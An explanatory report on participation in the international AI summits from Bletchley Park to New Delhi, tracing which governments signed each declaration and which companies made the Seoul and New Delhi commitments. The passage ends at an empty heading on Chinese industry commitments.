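# International participation in AI safety summits: which countries and companies take part, and why geographic breadth matters

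## The AI summits and what it means to take part

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2028. At each meeting so far, governments have endorsed a declaration, a non-binding text setting out their views on AI and what they intend to do about it. Companies and smaller groups of states have also made their own promises.

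Participation has grown from about 100 people at Bletchley to people from more than 100 countries in Paris. How much that growth matters depends on what taking part involves, which ranges from receiving an invitation to handing over an unreleased model for testing.

### Frontier AI and the first summit

The subject at Bletchley was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traces the then-new term to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations. That paper defined frontier models as highly capable models with "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The UK government, which hosted the summit, used a different definition in its introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). There, a frontier model is one that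 is highly capable across many kinds of work and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition the threshold rises as models improve, so the best model of November 2023 would fall far below it today, and a developer not invited to one summit may belong at the next.

The UK government argued for meeting in 2023 mostly because AI was advancing quickly. It said that models many times more powerful might arrive soon, that their developers could not always predict what they would be able to do, and that by default a wide range of people, including hostile ones, could get access to them. The two dangers it focused on were misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias and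 mass automation to international processes already under way, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the governments at Bletchley affirmed that many AI risks are international by nature and best addressed through international cooperation. They also resolved to bring in more countries.

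### The timetable

Each host chooses its summit's theme, and the agenda has widened from its narrow start as hosts have chosen themes that suit them. France expanded the programme to five topics, which the Council of the European Union listed in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). India arranged its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, from job skills to energy use. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* summarises the focus of each summit as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi.

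| Date | Host | Official name | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI |
| May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and security |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
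| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Development and inclusion |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| 2028 | UAE | To be announced | To be announced |

The New Delhi dates come from *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) and cover the whole event. The summit declaration itself is dated 18 and 19 February.

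Host countries hand the summit series on to one another. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, stated its interest in hosting the 2027 summit in a June press release, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It confirmed the offer in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit a few weeks later. In a speech there, President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the summit in 2027 and the UAE in 2028.

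### Invitations and texts

The host's main power is deciding whom to invite. The UK government wanted Bletchley to be a small, focused discussion among countries, companies, academics and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. The prime minister's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened talks with governments and leading developers in September 2023. People who were not invited could attend workshops beforehand at places like the Royal Society, or ask questions on social media. France opened its summit to a much wider group. Both choices make sense for their purpose, since it is hard to discuss how a model might help build a weapon in front of thousands of people, and just as hard to claim to speak for the world with thirty delegations.

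Officials write the declaration before the summit opens, as the European Union's files on the Paris summit show. In November 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, told member states that it intended to take part and to endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December the member states authorised it to negotiate. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission then showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected their comments, and delivered the final version on 4 February, six days before the opening. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February.

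India's text seems to have gone the same way. On 10 February 2026 the Council of the European Union circulated a revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) that reads like a finished document, except that the number of countries is a blank and the list of endorsers runs "A", "B", "C". What leaders still have to settle when they land, then, is mostly whether to put their names to it. (These papers cover only the EU's side. Late bargaining between a host and Washington or Beijing would leave no trace in them.)

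Summits produce two other kinds of document, which news reports often confuse with the declaration. The host may publish its own account of the summit as chair, as the United Kingdom did in *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Other governments do not sign this account. Companies also make commitments separately from states. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul.

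### Levels of participation

An invitation is the weakest form of participation, because it reflects the host's view of the guest and doesn't commit the guest to anything. Attending means a little more, depending on whom a government sends. France, for example, reserved one of its summit's two days for heads of state and government.

A state can attend a summit without endorsing its declaration, or endorse the declaration without attending. The United States and the United Kingdom both went to the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement, ThePrint reported. New Zealand is not on the UK government's list of countries present at Bletchley, yet it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. Because lists of signatories can stay open after a summit, the number of signatures is a poor guide to attendance. News On AIR reported that 88 countries and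 organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published on 21 February, and Vikaspedia later put the total at 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

A company's commitment goes further than a government's declaration because the company has to do what it promises, such as testing its models. Before Bletchley, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

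The next form of participation is joining a standing body that keeps working after a summit ends. The Bletchley summit led to an early example, an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries, set up to guide a scientific report on AI risks under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments recognize that joining such a body is a further step. Italy voted for the Paris statement in February 2025 but entered a reservation in the minutes about one of the projects in it, a platform for public-interest AI. It told the Council of the European Union that too few details were available and that it would therefore decide later whether to join.

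Letting others test one's models is the strongest form of participation. The developer gives up time and secrecy, and the results may be embarrassing, but outsiders get something they can check, which no declaration gives them. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met to discuss this kind of testing, and the companies in it agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the EU. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

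Twenty-eight countries and the EU had agreed the Declaration a day earlier, but more than half of them, including China and the UAE, were absent from the testing session. South Korea's government took part, though no Korean developer did. The UK government did not say in its statement whether the absent states had declined or had not been invited, so China's absence does not show whether it would accept outside testing. The participating governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be available. Countries outside the session could therefore get some benefit from it, at the participants' discretion.

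This order is rough. A state without its own frontier developer has no model to submit, so a place on a standing body may be the highest level of participation open to Rwanda or Chile, both of which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### What a signature obliges anyone to do

Taking part in a summit creates no legal obligations. No summit text so far is a treaty, and none comes with a penalty. EU officials classed both the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration as a "non-binding instrument", the EU's category for texts of this kind. The New Delhi drafters stressed the point, using the word "voluntary" ten times in the revised draft, which is about three pages long in the Council of the European Union's copy. Even at the Bletchley testing session, governments planned to invest in testing only "depending on their circumstances".

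Signing still carries some political weight, or the United States and the United Kingdom could have signed in Paris and ignored the declaration afterwards. But it can carry very little. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). ThePrint quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, telling an audience at the same summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government could hold both positions because the declaration was voluntary. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a state or a company will do, and its actions after signing are better evidence.

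### Plans for Geneva and the UAE

The Swiss have so far settled the outline of their summit more than its content. It will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second puts safety back on the programme by name. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can take part in a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to fit the country's neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

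The summit's budget is small. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the outcomes. To save money, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick in *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Ministers and officials may get more done without the ceremony, but a text that no national leader has signed is easier to ignore. The Federal Council says it wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but it does not promise a declaration in its August announcement.

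Geneva is also attractive because it hosts other AI meetings. NDTV reported that the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the yearly conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, and the UN chose the same city for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Little is public about the 2028 summit beyond the year and the host, the UAE. The UAE will first work with Switzerland as a partner on the Geneva meeting, Parmelin said in the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

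### Three questions about who takes part

None of the summit texts is legally binding, so the case for including more states and companies has to rest on something else. One possible reason is coordination. Signatories may do things together that they would not have done alone, such as testing models before release or publishing what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers can check this by looking at whether signatories changed their conduct after signing.

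Representation is a separate reason for including more countries. AI affects people in countries that build none of it, and they have a claim to be heard whether or not their presence makes anybody safer. But a text that ninety governments can all accept may commit each of them to less than a text written for ten.

Competitive pressure also gives developers an incentive to cut safety work, because a rival may gain by cutting its own. A developer in California that fears a rival in Hangzhou has little reason to slow down for a promise that only the Californians have made. It is much less clear whether it would slow down if both had made the promise but nobody could enforce it.

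## Which governments attended and signed, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China have signed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in New Delhi in 2026. In between, the United States signed at Seoul without China, and China signed in Paris without the United States. Most other governments have signed more consistently than either. The public lists of participants and signatories do not match well. At Seoul, nearly a third of the countries that signed the longer text are missing from the list of participants.

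### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. By region, they were:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe (9, and the EU) | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific (8) | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Middle East and Türkiye (4) | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, UAE |
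| Americas (4) | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Africa (3) | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

Chile is on the Declaration's list of countries represented but not on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, which officials last updated the day before the summit opened. New Zealand is on the attendee list but not the Declaration's, so it may have been at Bletchley even though it did not sign until October 2024.

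The summit was small, with about 150 people by the count in the UK government's chair's summary, including ministers, company executives, academics and civil society leaders. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the policy researcher Trisha Ray found the range of governments remarkable for such a meeting. They pointed to eight low- and middle-income countries that took part in the deliberations: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey.

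Hall and Ray were less impressed by who came from outside government, where they called the representation of the Global South "middling at best". The attendee list includes more than 40 academic and civil society bodies, but only six are based outside Europe and North America, among them the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Singapore. Hall and Ray put this down partly to logistics. The organisers told non-government participants they had a place a month or less before the summit, while a British visa took three weeks on average. Even with a month's notice, a researcher in Nairobi would have had about a week to spare, and would also have needed money for travel.

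China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening plenary, as did Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. His delegation called for international cooperation on AI safety and a larger role for developing countries in governing AI, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Wu's whereabouts on the second day are less clear. The UK government had planned for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reconvened her counterparts from other countries to agree next steps. The National (2023) reported beforehand that Sunak's group would include the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online. Wu was not in the official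 handshakes or the group photograph that day, and British officials would not say why. The day after, his ministry announced that he had been there. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* described the event he attended as a top-level ministerial meeting.

Hall and Ray placed Wu in the closed-door meetings of government leaders. A seat in Donelan's track seems more likely, because it fits the word "ministerial" and what Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on the first day. Dowden said some sessions were for "like-minded countries", "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters added that Wu was junior to the others taking part on the second day, so protocol may have kept him out of the photographs. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its summary of the day's three ministerial roundtables, names the British chairs but none of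 the other participants, so the official record does not settle the matter.

The ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had stayed out of the testing agreement from Sunak's session. China did join the summit's more general agreements, including the Declaration. Like every other country present, it also welcomed the plan for a scientific report on frontier AI.

### Seoul, May 2024

Different groups of governments adopted two texts at Seoul, a day apart. On 21 May, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak hosted a leaders' session by video. The EU and ten countries adopted the Seoul Declaration there: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

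These are the same ten countries that, with the EU, had agreed on testing on the second day at Bletchley six months earlier. This time the group issued its own declaration. In an annex, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders cited the outcome of the Bletchley testing session and said they wanted to develop an international network of key partners on the science of AI safety.

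The longer text came on 22 May, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to identify the point at which the risks of a frontier model become severe, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, the list gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. (The EU's signature still covered Ireland in part.)

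China attended the summit but joined neither text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that people from China's government, civil society, universities and companies took part in person, and that China engaged in the AI safety discussions on the ministers' day. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements.

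Neither account explains why China stayed out of the ministers' statement. The wording may be a clue. The ministers recognised that governments have an "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries. Governments had accepted much the same role in the Bletchley testing statement, which China also stayed out of. But two cases are weak evidence, and Beijing may have had quite different objections.

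The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments. All of them except China signed the ministerial statement.

Conversely, eight countries signed the statement without being on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have endorsed it from their capitals, or sent a diplomat whom the hosts did not count. Either way, not all 27 signatories sent full delegations, and Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* put the number of countries represented at 19.

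Seoul was therefore an exception to the trend of widening participation. Fewer governments attended than at Bletchley, and the number of international organisations on the official list fell from seven to three. Of the three African countries that signed, only Rwanda is on the list of participants.

### Paris, February 2025

After the earlier decline, participation grew at the Paris summit, which drew people from more than 100 countries. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories of the summit's statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

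Other sources give different totals, mostly for mundane reasons. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 73 entries, but these include organisations such as UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po, and Estonia appears twice. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. The French presidency said on the summit's second day that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Late signatures would explain the higher figures, though nobody seems to have published a list showing which countries signed late.

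The 58 countries that signed in Paris were about twice the Bletchley total, but much of the increase came from inside the EU. Six member states signed in their own names at Bletchley, and all 27 did so in Paris. The EU had represented the other 21 indirectly at Bletchley. Excluding EU members, the number of countries signing rose from 22 to 31.

The list of signatories still grew. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa signed for the first time, raising the number of African signatories from three to seven. Armenia, Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Uruguay were also new.

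Five of the developing countries that signed, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, also helped found the platform for public-interest AI that had made Italy hesitate. The other four founders were Finland, France, Germany and Slovenia.

Six countries that signed at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Any of the last four could be among the late signatories. But the United States and the United Kingdom openly refused to sign, and they gave different explanations.

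A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, who had succeeded Sunak as prime minister, said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The spokesperson also said, according to Reuters, that talks were continuing and that Britain would keep working with France on other initiatives. HCAMag quoted a more specific complaint from a British government spokesperson, that the declaration was not practical enough and had little to offer on global governance.

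Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was that the text did too little. This was slightly awkward for the country that started the series, because the signatories had specifically commended the Bletchley summit as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety.

The United States did not immediately give a reason for not signing the Paris statement, Reuters reported. The closest thing to a reason was Vice President JD Vance's remark at the summit about "hand-wringing about safety", cited in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) from the Washington think tank Brookings. That is a weak explanation, because the statement has only a short paragraph on trust and safety and dwells on risk much less than the Bletchley and Seoul statements did. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance. That passage is a likelier obstacle, given Washington's hostility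 to global governance of AI, but this is an inference from the text and from later American statements.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Reports of the New Delhi declaration give different numbers of endorsers, partly because some include international organisations and partly because the list kept growing. On 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories, according to Perrigo (2026), *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The next day The National reported 86 countries and two international organisations. News On AIR's announcement gave the combined total, 88 "countries and international organisations", so describing these endorsers as 88 countries is incorrect. By 12 March, Brookings put the combined total at 91.

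Even the lower figure of 86 is far above the 58 in Paris. This time the increase cannot have come from EU members, because they had all signed in Paris.

The United States signed in New Delhi, a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Brookings lists all the G7 countries among the endorsers, so the United Kingdom returned too. Brookings thought the American signature might show some openness to cooperation, provided it stays voluntary and non-binding. That seems fair, but voluntary, non-binding cooperation is a low bar.

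Perrigo, who covered the New Delhi summit for TIME, wrote that China was "all but absent". He noted that the summit fell in the same week as Chinese New Year and that India and China are strategic adversaries. Either could explain the thin attendance. India picked the dates, but he does not suggest that it did so to keep the Chinese away.

China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although it sent hardly anyone to the summit. Its delegation at Seoul had signed nothing. Chinese officials who stayed at home could not talk to their American or Indian counterparts between sessions, and such conversations are one of the few things a summit offers that a circulated document does not.

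Brookings put the number of visitors to the New Delhi summit at 300,000, compared with about 150 representatives at Bletchley. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, described the open access as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, led the UAE's delegation.

### Which countries kept coming

In the table below, "signed" means that a government endorsed the text, whether or not it sent anyone. "Attended" means that it went to the meeting but did not sign. South Korea, Kenya and Brazil are marked "not named" in the last column because neither The National nor Brookings names them among the endorsers, so they may or may not have signed.

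| Country | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Declaration, leaders (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed | Neither | Attended | Signed | Signed |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named |
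| UAE | Signed | Neither | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | Neither | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Neither | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| Brazil | Signed | Neither | Neither | Signed | Not named |

India and the UAE have the most consistent record of the eight. They signed everything except the Seoul leaders' declaration, which ten countries and the EU signed. South Korea signed every text through the Paris statement. Kenya signed the same texts as India through Paris, but it is not on the Seoul list of participants, so its attendance there is less certain. Brazil skipped Seoul and returned in Paris.

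The gaps in the American and British rows followed changes of government. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump's refused to sign in Paris. In Britain, Keir Starmer's government had replaced Rishi Sunak's. But China had the same leadership when it signed in 2023, did not sign at Seoul in 2024, and signed again in 2025. This suggests that Beijing judged each text on its merits, or at least on what it would have required of Chinese developers. If so, China would find it harder to sign a future declaration with firm language on outside testing than it did the last two.

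Some of the longest unbroken records belong to countries outside the table. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan signed all five texts, as did the EU. If the leaders' declaration is set aside, 19 countries signed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts without a break:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
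- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **Americas:** Canada and Chile
- **Middle East:** the UAE

The group has nineteen members, or twenty if New Zealand's late signature on the Bletchley Declaration counts. It includes all three original African signatories, as well as Switzerland and the UAE, which will host the next two summits. The United States and China, which build most of the world's frontier models, are not in the group.

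## Which companies took part and what they promised

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined in February 2025. They promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept from their models. In New Delhi in February 2026, a group of North American and Indian companies made milder promises about usage data and languages. Most of China's leading developers made neither set of promises, though many signed safety commitments at home.

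### Companies at Bletchley Park

The UK government's attendee list for Bletchley has 40 industry organisations. Half had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). China had two, the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. South Korea also had two, Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver.

No company from the UAE was on the list. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi research centre that builds its own language models, attended, but British officials listed it under academia and civil society. At the Seoul summit six months later, they listed it as an AI company.

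All the companies at the second day's session on testing were American or European. The two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, were not there, and as far as the public record shows, they made no promises at Bletchley.

### The Seoul signatories

The UK government named the original 16 companies in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The table lists them by home country, with the four later additions in the last column.

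| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic AI, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| UAE | G42, TII | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

Nine of the 16 companies had already joined the Bletchley testing session, counting Google and DeepMind as one. The other seven were Cohere, IBM, G42, Naver, Samsung, TII and Zhipu, so nearly all the additions came from outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, had not been on the Bletchley list at all.

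Several signatories also went to Seoul. TechRepublic named OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind among those present, and TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke of joining the other companies "here in Seoul".

The UK government claimed that the 16 represented the most significant AI companies in the world. That was generous, given that the only Chinese company among them was Zhipu. Zhipu ranked third by market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

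Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the Commitments would mean little without them. He adds that the companies that did not sign were not necessarily uninterested, but he does not say why they did not sign. Alibaba and Tencent made no promises about their own models, though The Hindu noted that both had invested in Zhipu, which did sign.

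The UK government added the four later signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. It called them only "additional organisations" in the update note to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. This raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. There were still 20 signatories in total in December 2025, when the research non-profit METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

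### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. They cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined by comparison with the most advanced models, as the UK government had done before Bletchley. A signatory whose models have fallen well behind could therefore argue that the Commitments don't apply to it until it catches up.

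AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main promises follow one another like steps in a procedure:

1. The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life. This includes an assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, which are the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It then monitors how close its models are to those points.
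3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting the parameters of an unreleased model from theft.
4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If nothing can bring the risk down that far, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
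5. It publishes a safety framework that shows how it is doing all this. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025.

For example, suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Biologists test a new model for the developer and find that it gives real help. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, and the biologists try again. If they can still get help, the developer's commitment requires it not to release the model until it finds a safeguard that works.

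The fourth step is the most demanding because it could cost a company a product. Most of the others require it to test, plan and publish, which the more cautious developers were doing already. (OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed out on the day that her company had adopted a framework of this kind the year before.)

The signatories also promised to keep investing in better ways to measure risk, and to give named people at each company the responsibility and resources to carry out the framework. They affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and providing tools that let users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

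The companies' commitments let them withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why. This freedom to change is sensible when the science is young, but it also lets a company loosen a threshold that has become inconvenient.

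### What the Commitments leave out

Each signatory assesses its own models and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody inspects the companies. Each company should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking its work, so a company that involves none could keep this promise by saying so.

At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to Politico, as cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Seoul text, which came a few weeks later, did not fix this lack of outside access.

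The nearest thing to an inspector is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. If signatories cannot publish some details, they should share them with "trusted actors", which include that government. Zhipu would report to the Chinese government, G42 to the Emirati government and OpenAI to the US government. No single body is sure to see everything the companies disclose, and a company has no right to see what its foreign rivals disclose in private.

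Like the summit declarations, the pledges are not legally binding (Rama, 2024), and there is no penalty for breaking them. A company that misses the deadline risks some embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy, according to METR.

The companies did not agree on common thresholds. Each would keep its promise even if one stopped at a model that gives a novice modest help with a pathogen and another stopped only at a model that could design a new pathogen. The signatories accepted that thresholds should align with relevant agreements their governments had joined, but the ministers at Seoul had not agreed on common thresholds either.

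Some experts who welcomed the Commitments wanted to close these gaps. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK government's announcement that thresholds need to be interoperable, so that each developer's safety also protects others. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley, said regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promises.

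Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, was more hopeful. He expected the Commitments to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Published frameworks give outsiders something to hold a company to, which they lacked before. But companies are hard to compare when each has chosen its own measure of danger.

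### The New Delhi commitments

The promises companies made in New Delhi have little to do with severe risks. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February 2026.

The signatories promised to study how people use their systems and to publish the results as anonymised totals. The aim is to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. They also promised to improve how they test models in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South.

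The deadline for the promise on usage data is the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Both details come from *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group.

The Asia Group names eleven signatories:

| Home country | New Delhi signatories |
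|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| India | BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket |
| Canada | Cohere |

Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same companies except Amazon and Cohere, so the status of those two is less certain. All seven North American companies had signed at Seoul, but none of the four Indian ones had. Neither list includes a company from China, South Korea, the UAE or Europe.

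Some of the missing companies were at the summit. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, gave a keynote about the danger of depending on foreign AI suppliers. G42 was part of a group that announced a supercomputer for India. Both companies had signed at Seoul, so they were not opposed to joint promises in general.

American companies sent their most senior people. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reported that Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also attended. According to Axios (2026), Altman and Amodei did not hold hands with each other when Prime Minister Narendra Modi got a line of executives to raise their joined hands on stage. Their companies nevertheless signed the same commitments.

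Another consultancy, DGA Group, wrote in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that safety was not a core theme of the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

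Brakel's complaint seems right about the content of the promises. At New Delhi, no signatory promised to hold back a dangerous model, though those that had signed at Seoul remained committed to doing so. Testing in more languages may still improve safety a little, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in an untested language.

### The Chinese industry commitments

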